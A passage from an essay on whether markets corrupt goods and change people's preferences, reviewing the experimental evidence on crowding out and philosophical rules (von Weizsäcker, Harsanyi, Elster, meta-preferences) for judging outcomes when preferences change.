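Sandel credits Hirsch with the insight that markets can change the goods they distribute, and uses it to argue that some markets are corrupting. In an essay for Boston Review, he separates this objection from the objection that markets are unfair. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family may not have chosen freely, and fairer conditions would answer the fairness objection. The corruption objection would remain even if everyone were equally rich, because it is about a good losing its value when people buy and sell it.

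Friendship is his clearest example, since a hired friend is not a friend. A kidney is at the other extreme, since a bought one works just as well. Most of his cases are somewhere between the two, such as the custom wedding speeches that one website sold for $149. Buying a speech takes away only part of its value. A best man could still move the groom to tears with it, but most grooms would think less of the speech if they found out where it came from.

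This argument is still close to Hirsch's, and the groom's own preferences are enough to show the loss. Sandel goes further in discussing a market in walrus hunting. Inuit communities may hunt a limited number of walruses, and some would like to sell part of that quota to outsiders who want to shoot one at close range, often to complete a list of species. The Inuit would earn money, the hunters would complete their lists, and no more walruses would die than the quota already allows. By the preference-satisfaction standard, this is an improvement. Sandel replies that a wish to kill a helpless animal for the sake of a list should not count, and that the sale corrupts the purpose of an exemption meant to protect a way of life. He accepts that people can dispute both judgements, but argues that they have to debate such judgements before deciding whether to allow the market, and that preferences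 alone cannot settle them.

In her reply in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz agrees that markets shape culture and character, but thinks that worries about corruption give "little guidance" on where to use markets. Putting a price on something often does not change how people value it. For example, a paid carer can love the children she looks after. Some purchases, such as a wedding speech, may be in poor taste, but that is no reason to ban them, because a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude". The loss of altruistic motives is a reason to keep some activities outside the market, but it does not settle whether housing, transport or blood should be among them.

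She would ask instead how a market affects supply and equality. If payment greatly increases the supply of something people need, the initial case for allowing payment is strong. This advice is sensible, but the supply has to include what people were providing informally. The nursery increased the number of free Saturdays in the street from four in five to all of them, and four of the five families were still worse off.

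On equality, Satz points to a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people, in which patients' relatives and friends gave kidneys in exchange for kidneys for their loved ones. Many people who reject a market in kidneys accept such chains. She thinks this is because money cannot buy a place in the chain, so rich and poor have the same standing. That is a good explanation, but Sandel offers another, that a chain can preserve the idea of a kidney as a gift. Both explanations fit people's approval of the chains, so that approval does not show that equality is their reason.

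Brennan and Jaworski give a more radical reply in *Are There Some Things Money Should Not Buy?*, the opening chapter of *Markets Without Limits*. They argue that if something is wrong to sell, that is because people should not have it at all. If people may have a thing, there can be good objections to how they trade it, but not to trading it as such. Against the complaint that payment sends a disrespectful message, they hold that the meaning of money is a social convention and could have been different. In some countries, for example, wedding guests bring cash in an envelope, and nobody takes it as a sign that they didn't care enough to choose a present. Sandel himself reports that gift cards, which are close to cash, have become the most popular holiday gift request in the United States.

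If the meaning of payment is only a convention, a society that gains a lot from a market might do better to change the convention than to ban the market. But one person cannot change a convention, and a guest who brings cash where others consider it rude will still offend. The circle would still have closed under a new convention, because each departure left the remaining families with more work, whatever they thought of paying for childcare. And if someone who used to be hurt by a gift of cash comes to prefer it, her preferences may have changed, which raises Satz's problem again.

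## Evidence that markets and payments change what people want

Satz's argument depends on the factual claim that markets play an important part in shaping people's preferences. Researchers have mostly tested this on a small scale, by introducing a payment or a fine and recording what people then do. Many look for crowding out, in which the payment or fine weakens a non-monetary motive. In *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, Satz (2019) draws on this research to argue that markets can erode the honesty and public spirit that markets depend on to work well. But people also change their behaviour because of new prices, information or options, so evidence of crowding out does not always show that their preferences have changed.

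### A fine for late parents

In 1998, private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 20-week experiment at ten of these centres. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks, those centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

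| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. A further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant. Satz writes that parents doubled the amount of time they were late, but the researchers counted late arrivals, not minutes.

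Satz thinks the fine weakened the parents' sense that they ought not to take advantage of the teachers, an explanation Gneezy and Rustichini also consider. Before the fine, parents might have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness they should not abuse. Once the fine was introduced, the teacher's extra time looked like a service for sale, and a fairly cheap one, since a babysitter earned 10 shekels in 30 to 40 minutes. This doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

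Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is based on what parents learned about the manager, not on morals. At first, parents did not know how she would respond to frequent lateness, and she might even have excluded the child. A manager willing to do that would be unlikely to bother with a fine of 10 shekels, so parents could take the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. They would still have believed this after the fine was withdrawn. The explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first three or four weeks, as parents would have tested the manager's patience before relying on it. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

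They later ran a similar experiment, reported in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and recorded each family's lateness separately. Late arrivals again rose under the fine, and this time rose significantly further after it ended. We should expect parents who have learned that lateness has no serious consequences to be late more often once it is free. The increase under the fine was largest among families who had often been late before it. If the fine increased lateness mainly by removing conscientious parents' scruples, we might expect the largest change among families who had rarely been late, though those families may also have had less need to be late.

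Fines do not always have this effect. Online respondents who imagined being the parents generally said that a fine would make them more punctual, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Drivers already know that running a red light carries a penalty, so a higher fine is unlikely to make them think the authorities are more lenient than they had supposed.

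### Situations and lasting changes

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) distinguish preferences that depend on the situation from preferences that experience has lastingly changed. Someone may haggle with a car dealer but not with her sister. She is the same person both times, but the situation affects which of her preferences she acts on. A payment can have this effect by making an exchange with a neighbour feel like one with a dealer. Years of dealing with people for money could also lastingly change what she cares about, so that she starts keeping track of what her sister owes her.

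Even on Satz's explanation, the Haifa parents may have had the first kind of preference. Suppose a mother would rather buy an extra half hour than rush from work, but would rather rush than exploit a teacher's kindness. Before the fine, she thinks being late would exploit the teacher, so she rushes. After the fine, she thinks she is buying a service, so she comes late. Her ranking stays the same, and only her view of what being late amounts to has changed.

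If people don't return to their old behaviour after a payment or fine is removed, that doesn't prove that their preferences have changed. In Haifa, parents may have remembered what they learned from the fine. A better experiment would include some centres that imposed no fine but told parents they would never exclude a child for lateness. If these parents became as late as those who were fined, information alone could explain the effect. The researchers would also need to observe parents somewhere the fine had never applied, such as when collecting their children from a neighbour who minded them for free. Parents would be late there too if they had become less considerate, but not if they had only learned something about the day-care centre.

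The same design would work for a market. Researchers would randomly assign people to live with or without it, preferably for years, then put everyone in the same new situation with the same information. Most experiments on markets last about an hour and end before the last step.

### An offer of money for a nuclear waste site

Arrow believed that paying for blood would leave people's generosity intact. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) note that he and the economist Robert Solow both assumed that a price incentive simply adds to an altruistic motive. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this assumption in Switzerland by asking residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asking again with an offer of compensation.

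The offer made people less willing to accept the site. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, the share who would accept it fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey, of 206 residents.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered one possible reason, that a large offer made the site seem more dangerous, but reported that few residents saw such a connection. Satz suggests that residents may have felt bribed. She writes that for someone with a civic motive, doing a thing for money is "simply not the same act" as doing it for free.

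This explanation is plausible, but it counts against treating the result as a change of preference. If hosting the site for money is a different act from hosting it as a duty, the two questions gave residents different options to compare. A resident could rank hosting as a duty first, refusing second and hosting for money third. She would then say yes to the original question and no to the offer without changing her mind. To find a change in her ranking, the researchers would have had to withdraw the offer convincingly and ask the original question again. The residents were also answering a survey, and a community that had to negotiate over a real site might behave differently.

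The survey is still a serious problem for Arrow's assumption, because a simple sum of motives cannot explain how people responded to the payment. But it does not show that payments usually weaken other motives. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), a review of the research, found compelling evidence both for crowding out and for crowding in, where an incentive strengthens the motive people already had. The question is still open for newer policies. *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing* (Eßer, 2026) uses an online experiment on fuel purchases to study crowding effects, which could make a carbon price reduce demand by more or less than its cost to drivers alone would.

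### Saving a mouse, alone or in a market

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested markets more directly in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Some participants chose between receiving 10 euros and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. The deaths were real, and participants first watched a video of mice dying from gas. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, so the experimenters saved the mice that participants spared.

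Among people deciding alone, 46% (57 of 124) took the money. In the market, 72% of sellers (26 of 36) accepted 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral values. Discover Magazine reports that when they replaced the mice with coupons, sellers in the market gave up the coupons about as often as people deciding alone.

Falk and Szech's explanations do not require people's preference rankings to change. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggests that people in large markets excuse themselves by thinking "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." Szech mentions the need to share guilt. A seller who tells himself that his refusal would make no difference may care about the mouse as much as he did before. Breyer and Weimann (2014) disputed the result itself, arguing in *Of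 Morals, Markets and Mice* that the data should be read in exactly the opposite way.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the comparison was between people who made one choice alone and people who traded in a market for ten rounds. Repetition might therefore explain the larger number of deals, so the economists varied the market and the number of rounds separately.

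They also replaced the mouse with a person. Participants could share 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, two people bargained over the split. In the other, one person decided which splits to accept and a passive partner received the rest. People saw this as a moral choice. Of 62 people in a separate group, 61 expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

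| Share who accepted 10 francs or less | One round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without a market | 41% (42 of 102) | 69% (68 of 98) |
| With a market | 42% (41 of 98) | 75% (79 of 106) |

Comparing one round without a market to ten rounds with a market gives almost the same increase that Falk and Szech found. But when the number of rounds is the same, the difference is only five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

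Repetition raises the share in the table partly because people had ten chances to give in and are counted if they did so even once. If we use each person's typical price instead, the share is 57% both with and without the market. That is still higher than in a single round, so repetition itself seems to have had some effect.

In the ten rounds without a market, people who named the same price every time were no more willing to take the money than people who chose only once. The increase came entirely from the 57 of 98 participants whose price varied. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have given these people permission to be selfish in another. Since only one randomly chosen round counted, someone who was torn could also take the money in some rounds and leave the outcome partly to chance. Most participants changed their price even though the money and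 the operation stayed the same, which makes it hard to infer a fixed ranking from a single choice, whether or not the choice is made in a market.

Bartling and colleagues conclude that economists know less than they had thought about how markets affect morals, but they do not claim that markets never affect them. Their conclusion seems right, and it means that the mouse experiment gives Satz's premise very little support.

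### Forty-five experiments on one question

A single experiment can mislead because of its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They selected 50 designs at random from 95 proposals, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. In January 2022 they ran all 45 online with 18,123 participants, about 400 per design. Twenty-three of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other participants.

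On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from the competitive condition and one from the control condition, the competitor would have behaved less morally about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

Results varied across the designs much more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues also had the teams rate one another's designs, and found evidence of a negative effect in the lower-rated half but not in the upper half.

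The organisers' average is more trustworthy than one drawn from published studies because they decided in advance how to analyse the results and reported every design. But competition is only one feature of markets. People compete for a school prize without trading anything, while a farmer and a shopkeeper who have traded with each other for 20 years may hardly compete. The experiments were also too short to show how a working life in a competitive market affects someone's character.

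Satz cites some older evidence about longer exposure to economic ideas. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account and a public one. The experimenters multiplied the money in the public account and shared it among the group. Across eleven versions of the experiment, people put an average of about 49% into the public account, while first-year graduate students in economics put in only 20%. Studying economics may teach people to be selfish, but selfish people may also be more likely to study economics, and first-year students have not had much time to learn it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test economics students before and after their course and compare any change with that in similar students who studied something else.

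### Rewards for giving blood

Satz writes that "it turns out Arrow was wrong" about blood, because numerous studies show that financial incentives can crowd out altruism. A Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) provides some direct evidence for this. It found that an offer of payment reduced women's willingness to become blood donors, but not men's.

But the largest studies support Arrow on supply. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Drives that offered rewards collected more blood, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. Rewards did not raise the share of donors the Red Cross turned away as ineligible, which somewhat eases Titmuss's worry about quality. Many of the extra donors had left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, so the net gain was smaller.

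The supply of blood can rise even when a reward weakens some donors' motives for giving. Suppose 100 people give blood without pay, and a reward puts off 20 of them but attracts 40 others. There are now 120 donors, so Arrow can be right that a reward increases supply while Titmuss is right that it discourages some donors.

Behavior after a reward ends is more informative about preferences. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), by the same economists, reports an experiment in which the Red Cross offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. More people donated, and some changed the timing of their donations, but there were no long-term effects. If the cards had destroyed people's willingness to give for nothing, donations should have been lower after the offer ended. The result suggests that a brief reward does no lasting damage, but it does not show what would happen in a country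 where people had grown up thinking of blood as something to sell.

### Societies with more and fewer markets

Researchers compare societies because they cannot randomly raise some children with markets and others without them. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) asked people in 15 societies, from foragers to American wage earners, to divide money with an anonymous stranger. They measured a society's exposure to markets by how much of its food people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Where people bought more of their food, they tended to offer strangers a more equal share.

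Benjamin Enke (2023), in *Market Exposure and Human Morality*, used folklore to study preindustrial societies. Across 943 groups, those with more trade tended to have stories that gave more weight to trust, kindness and moral rules that apply to everyone. Societies that already trusted strangers may have found it easier to trade with them, so moral values could have led to trade. To address this, Enke compared neighbouring groups and used geographic conditions that encourage trade, such as being near an old trade route. He regards the results as tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference.

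People often cite findings like these in defence of markets, and the findings make it harder to believe that markets generally make people selfish. Bartling and colleagues describe the cross-cultural evidence as correlational, and a game with an anonymous stranger may feel more familiar to people who are used to shops. But if markets do make people fairer to strangers, Satz's premise about preferences is true. The charge of circularity depends only on markets changing what people want, for better or worse. A fair-minded trader might well disagree with her grandmother, who shared generously with relatives and distrusted everyone else, about whether a market has improved their village.

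Satz concludes in her 2019 article that the evidence on motives is "devastating" for the view that markets produce stable cooperation, but the studies of fines and payments are too mixed to support so strong a conclusion. She also grants that crowding out is not inevitable and that nobody can predict the overall effect in advance.

Part of her argument does not depend on them. She points out that a market makes it easier for people to leave a shared project, as when a family hires private security instead of working with its neighbours to make the street safe. She is probably right that such exits can weaken cooperation, but this is the process Hirsch described, and it can happen without any change in preferences.

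### Work and whole economies

Satz expects the labour market to change people most, and the experiments on mice and late parents do not test this. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Bowles relied partly on decades of research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues. Kohn found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work came to value independence more, both for themselves and for their children, while people who worked under close supervision put more weight on obedience. Because people who already value independence may look for jobs that offer it, Kohn's team followed some workers for ten years. They concluded that people's jobs and values influenced each other.

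This is better evidence of a lasting change than any of the payment experiments, because people applied the values from their jobs to their children. It also fits Smith's account of the pin factory. But Kohn found a similar pattern in Poland under socialism, which suggests that the amount of control people have over their work matters more than whether a private employer buys it. As with the state-owned pin factory, the relevant comparison for Satz's argument is between regimes that give workers different amounts of control.

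Germany provides some evidence about the effects of whole economies. It was divided for four decades between a socialist East and a capitalist West, and reunited in 1990. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2007) found that, years after reunification, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. It estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Some of the difference may reflect beliefs about what the state can do well rather than preferences. Still, people who had grown up under different regimes disagreed about which kind of regime they wanted, as the charge of circularity requires.

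The premise is therefore best supported for arrangements people live under for years, such as a job or a whole economic system. For one-off payments and fines, the evidence clearly shows that people respond to more than the price, but what they think the payment means can explain most of this evidence. None of the evidence gives much reason to think that buying and selling apples changes people's preferences about anything other than apples.

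## Ways to judge outcomes when preferences change

Jobs and economic systems probably change what people want, so anyone who judges them by preference satisfaction has to decide which preferences count. Von Weizsäcker compares the difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He adds that the rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to judge outcomes when preferences change, and the example of one person from the harvest village is enough to compare them.

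Rosa grew up with sharing, which gives her household 10 coins and 12 suppers a season, and she values a supper at 3 coins. Then the village switches to hiring. Wages are a little higher than in the earlier example, so she gets 37 coins and 2 suppers. After ten years of hiring, she values a supper at 1 coin. Her score for an outcome is the number of coins plus the value she places on the suppers, in coins.

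| | Sharing | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa before the change | 46 | 43 |
| Rosa after the change | 22 | 39 |

At first she prefers sharing, and later she prefers hiring. Like the villagers' totals, the scores represent how she ranks the outcomes at each time, not how satisfied she is.

### The same tastes with different skills

Stigler and Becker would deny that Rosa has two rankings. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they assume that people's basic tastes neither change over time nor differ much between people. On their account, a household wants market goods only because it can combine them with time and skill to produce other things, such as the enjoyment of music. As a music lover's skill grows, she needs less time and fewer goods to produce the same enjoyment, so she produces more of it.

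Past heroin use reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, so the same amount of euphoria takes more of the drug. A user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria as its cost rises will take more heroin while feeling less euphoric, even though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker suggest that advertising also leaves tastes unchanged, and that it leads a buyer to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give her more of something she always wanted, such as prestige.

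On this view, Rosa has always wanted company. Enjoying a supper takes some skill, such as knowing the neighbours' news and getting their jokes, and she has lost that skill after ten years with few suppers. She still ranks everything as she did before, but she gets less company from each supper.

This thesis seems very hard to test. Stigler and Becker say that it "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They call it trivial in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply standard reasoning as widely as they can. Particular versions do make predictions. For example, their account of addiction implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive drug will not reduce addicts' use by much. But if addicts did cut down sharply, an economist could revise the account of the skill and still hold that tastes are stable. Similarly, if the villagers invited Rosa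 to supper every night for a month and her enjoyment came back, economists would still disagree about whether she had recovered a skill or a taste.

Under this theory, the economist no longer has to choose between two rankings, but must find out how much satisfaction Rosa gets with each set of skills, which her purchases do not reveal. If all four scores are on one scale, the switch to hiring took her from 46 to 39 and left her worse off. But suppose she has also become good at enjoying quiet evenings, which adds 20 points to both of her later scores. Sharing would then be worth 42 to her and hiring 59, so the switch would have taken her from 46 to 59 and left her better off. She would buy the same things in either case, because adding 20 points to every option does not change which one is best.

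They could reveal it if she had foreseen the change and chosen hiring anyway. Stigler and Becker reason this way about a heroin user who accurately anticipates the harm, and conclude that preventing him from using the drug would make him worse off. Few people foresee their own future so accurately. Stigler and Becker also set out to explain behaviour, not to propose a rule for judging regimes. An economist who turned their theory into such a rule would also have to correct for false advertisements, since a buyer who only believes that she has more prestige has not got what she wanted.

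### Earlier preferences, later preferences, or both

If Rosa does have two rankings, the simplest rule is to use one of them. By her earlier preferences, hiring is worse than sharing, 43 to 46. To use earlier preferences, an economist needs to know what people wanted before the regime could affect them. Rosa can report that, but her children cannot, because they have only lived with hiring. Using earlier preferences also gives strange results for education. Satz's boy hated his reading lessons at six, so by his earlier preferences the school should have excused him from them.

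Hiring is better by Rosa's later preferences, 39 to 22. One reason to trust these more is that by then she has lived with both regimes. Von Weizsäcker uses later preferences to defend markets. He thinks entrepreneurs sometimes introduce products that most people would have voted against, and that once people are used to such a product, they show by buying it that they consider it an improvement. He argues that the economy would stagnate if a majority had to approve each new product first, because people favour what they are used to.

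But the later preferences depend on the decision. If the village had kept sharing, Rosa would still value a supper at 3 coins, and her later preferences would favour sharing. Designers of AI systems also have to decide which preferences to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares formal objectives that use a person's earlier or later preferences.

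A more cautious rule counts a change as an improvement only if the person prefers the new outcome both before and after the change. This before-and-after agreement test does not settle whether hiring at 37 coins is an improvement, because Rosa's earlier and later preferences rank the outcomes differently. If hiring brought 41 coins, it would pass the test, because she would prefer it by both her earlier preferences (47 to 46) and her later ones (43 to 22).

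With this test, the economist does not have to decide which Rosa matters more or compare how satisfied each one is, and a regime cannot pass just by winning people over afterwards. But the test gives no answer where the rankings conflict, which is where Satz's objection applies. The village must still have one regime or the other, and if it makes only the changes that pass the test, it will keep the regime it started with.

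### Adding up the scores

When the rankings conflict, one could still compare the options by adding their scores. Sharing gets 46 before the change and 22 after it, for a total of 68. Hiring gets 43 and 39, for a total of 82. Hiring wins because Rosa's later preference for it is much stronger than her earlier preference for sharing.

This calculation assumes that a point means as much before the change as after it. The points are coins, and a coin may have meant more to Rosa when she had only ten. If both of her earlier scores were multiplied by ten, she would still have made all the same choices, but the totals would be 482 for sharing and 469 for hiring, so sharing would win. The result depends on which scale is right, and her choices at either time do not show that.

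The economist John Harsanyi addressed changing tastes in *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953–54). In later work, he argued that people routinely compare satisfactions across different tastes by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He thought these comparisons had a factual basis because the same psychological laws apply to everyone and tastes differ for reasons such as upbringing. To compare the two Rosas, an observer would imagine living with hiring as someone who hardly misses the suppers, then living with sharing as someone who loves them, and judge which would be more satisfying.

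But the observer's own upbringing can distort the comparison. Someone raised on village suppers may imagine the later Rosa's life as lonelier than it is. The philosopher John Broome also objected that a cause of someone's preferences is not an object of preference. Rosa's upbringing explains why she likes suppers, but even a complete explanation of that kind would not tell an observer how to rank having her upbringing against having another one. Harsanyi was probably right that people make rough comparisons like this with some success. Most of us can tell that a friend is happier in her new job, even though her tastes have changed. Such comparisons are less likely to be accurate enough to decide between whole economic systems.

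In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person who expects her values to change should decide using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If Rosa's four scores are on one scale, she should prefer sharing only if her earlier preferences get more than 85% of the weight, the point at which both regimes average 42.4. An advantage of this method is that neither self can simply overrule the other. But Rosa still has to choose the weights, and a person who has spent ten years with hiring may well choose different ones from a person who has not.

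She also has to decide which future selves to include. If the village keeps sharing, no future Rosa will value a supper at 1 coin. If she counts only the selves each choice would produce, sharing scores 46 both now and later, while hiring scores 43 now and 39 later. Sharing then wins whatever weights she uses, although hiring won when she added up all four scores.

### A chain of improvements

Von Weizsäcker tries to rank outcomes without comparing satisfaction across different tastes. His theory applies when preferences change in favour of the status quo, so that someone who prefers a new outcome before she has it still prefers it once she is used to it. In his example, a person in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will want to stay in Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences meet this condition automatically, and Rosa's meet it too.

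Suppose the village offers her a mixed arrangement before it switches entirely to hiring. Half the farms hire and half share, which gives her 26 coins and 7 suppers. Someone used to 7 suppers values each one at 2 coins.

| What Rosa is used to | Value of a supper | Score if she stays | Score if she moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing (10 coins, 12 suppers) | 3 coins | 46 | 47 for the mixed arrangement |
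| Mixed (26 coins, 7 suppers) | 2 coins | 40 | 41 for hiring |
| Hiring (37 coins, 2 suppers) | 1 coin | 39 | 22 for sharing |

At first, Rosa would refuse to go straight from sharing to hiring. But she prefers the mixed arrangement to sharing, and once she is used to it, she prefers hiring to the mixed arrangement. She then refuses to go straight back to sharing.

She would not go back in smaller steps either. With two suppers, she would pay less than 5 coins for another five. With seven, she would pay less than 10 coins for five more. So she could return to twelve suppers only if she had more than 22 coins left, and sharing gives her 10. The same reasoning applies to any number of steps. Rosa gives up suppers only for at least their current value to her, which is higher than it will be once she has fewer, and she pays no more than their current value to get suppers, which is lower than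 it will be once she has more. Any round trip therefore leaves her with more coins than she started with, so she never returns to her exact starting position.

Von Weizsäcker uses this to define progress. Hiring ranks above sharing because a chain of improvements leads from sharing to hiring and none leads back. He shows that, under certain conditions, this order of outcomes behaves like a single fixed ranking, even though the person's tastes change along the way. In Rosa's case, small enough steps would take her from sharing to hiring for any pay above 30 coins, while a single jump would require more than 40.

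The conditions matter, because change that favours the status quo is not enough to rule out circles. Von Weizsäcker shows this with an example of three outcomes, adapted here to three jobs. Suppose a farmer ranks fishing first, then farming, then weaving. If she takes up fishing, she comes to rank weaving first, then fishing, then farming. If she then takes up weaving, she comes to rank farming first, then weaving, then fishing. She prefers each new job to the previous one both before and after she moves, so every move passes the before-and-after agreement test, yet the third move makes her a farmer again.

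To exclude such circles, von Weizsäcker assumes that outcomes are amounts of goods that can vary smoothly, that preferences do not suddenly reverse when goods or tastes change slightly, and that people want more of everything. He also assumes that if two sets of tastes disagree about which bundles are exactly as good as a given one, no other bundle is exactly as good as it under both. For more than two goods, he adds an assumption that any chain can be replaced by a more direct one. These conditions seem reasonable for bread and wine, but they less clearly hold for farming, fishing and weaving, because these do not change smoothly from one to another.

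A different objection is that a person at the start of a chain of preference changes may have good reason to avoid its end. Albert and Hahnel quote the philosopher Jon Elster's childhood fantasy of walking from any point to any other without ever going uphill, because the landscape changed with his path. They also quote Pollak's example of a nonsmoker who would never agree to smoke three packs of cigarettes a day but chooses to smoke half a pack. Once he is used to half a pack, he prefers a whole one, and so on up to three. Each step is an improvement by his preferences at the time. Pollak was "loath to conclude" that this made the smoker better off, and thought it showed only that the smoker did not understand how habits form.

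Von Weizsäcker assumes that people who start from the same position would choose a series of improvements over staying put, even if they know their preferences will change along the way. He considers this a rather weak assumption, and it does describe how most people feel about getting richer. But a nonsmoker who knew where smoking would lead would stay put. Rosa might also stay put if she knew at the start that she would end up with an outcome she scores at 43 instead of 46.

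Her refusal does not settle the matter, since the later Rosa would refuse just as firmly to go back. We don't think a man who has slowly learned to like olives has made a mistake because he hated them as a boy. The chain does show that Rosa's tastes can move more easily in one direction than in the other. But this may not make hiring better, and the smoker's case is a strong reason to doubt that it does.

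Von Weizsäcker's later paper *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences change in favour of the status quo. He may be right about stability, but a bad regime can become stable this way too.

### Informed preferences and sour grapes

Many philosophers would filter Rosa's preferences before using them to judge outcomes. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she were calm, knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. Defenders of welfare economics can interpret the first welfare theorem in terms of true preferences. They can then say that a market serves people badly when it misleads them and that the government may have to intervene.

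This filter deals well with false advertisements, but it doesn't resolve Rosa's case, because she knows the facts both before and after the change. One might also require experience of both options. John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers. Albert and Hahnel report a similar idea of Gintis's, which is to let a person try every option and then ask which she liked best. Rosa has tried both regimes and prefers hiring. But suppose she has a cousin who grew up with hiring, married into a village with sharing, and after ten years there values a supper at 3 coins. The cousin has also tried both regimes, and she prefers sharing. The two women have the same information, but their preferences differ because they acquired it in a different order.

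Late in his career, Harsanyi suggested that everyone shares certain basic desires, such as those for material comfort, good health, friendship and control over one's own life. A list like this could show that a regime is bad if it leaves people ill and friendless. It does not help much with Rosa, because coins serve comfort, suppers serve friendship, and her weighting of the two has changed.

Elster proposed filtering preferences by how people come to have them. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, he asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who went by the fox's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Elster calls a preference formed this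 way an adaptive preference. Von Weizsäcker uses the same term for any change in preferences that favours the status quo, even when every option remains open.

A test of informed preferences would exclude the fox's preference, because he has a false belief about the grapes. It would not exclude the preference of a fox who knew the grapes were sweet but had stopped wanting them. Elster's filter excludes both, which is its main advantage. It may also apply to Rosa. Once all her neighbours were working for wages, she could no longer have twelve suppers a season, and perhaps she stopped caring about them because they were out of reach. If so, we should disregard her later preference and go by her earlier one.

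But before the change, nobody in the village was allowed to hire. Rosa may have learned to love suppers because she could not have the money instead. An economist who excluded all adaptive preferences might have to exclude both of her rankings and would then have no ranking left to judge the outcome by. To tell whether a preference is adaptive, the economist would also have to know what Rosa would have wanted with more options, and nobody has observed that.

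Some adaptive preferences seem sensible. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adjusted her wants to her options, and it would be odd to ignore her love of teaching for that reason. One of the quotations that open Elster's chapter is the prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. One way to distinguish the dancer from the fox is to ask what they think of their own preferences. The dancer can know why she came to love teaching and still be glad that she does, while the fox would probably be embarrassed to hear that he dislikes grapes because he can't reach them.

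### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Albert and Hahnel quote Bertrand Russell's remark that we may prefer bridge to poetry and yet think it better to prefer poetry. A rule based on meta-preferences would count a change of taste as an improvement if the person wants to have the new taste.

The economist David George argued in *Preference Pollution* (2001) that markets are good at satisfying the preferences people have but bad at giving them the preferences they would like to have. If a company gives Ana a craving for sweets that she would rather not have, she can't buy her old taste back. The company earns money from the craving and pays her nothing for the harm, much as a factory pays its neighbours nothing for the smoke it blows over them.

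Meta-preferences explain Pollak's smoker well. Today he prefers smoking three packs to smoking none, but he may also wish he had never acquired the habit. If his earlier self would have agreed, his meta-preferences pass the before-and-after agreement test, and we can say, without replacing his judgement with our own, that acquiring it made him worse off.

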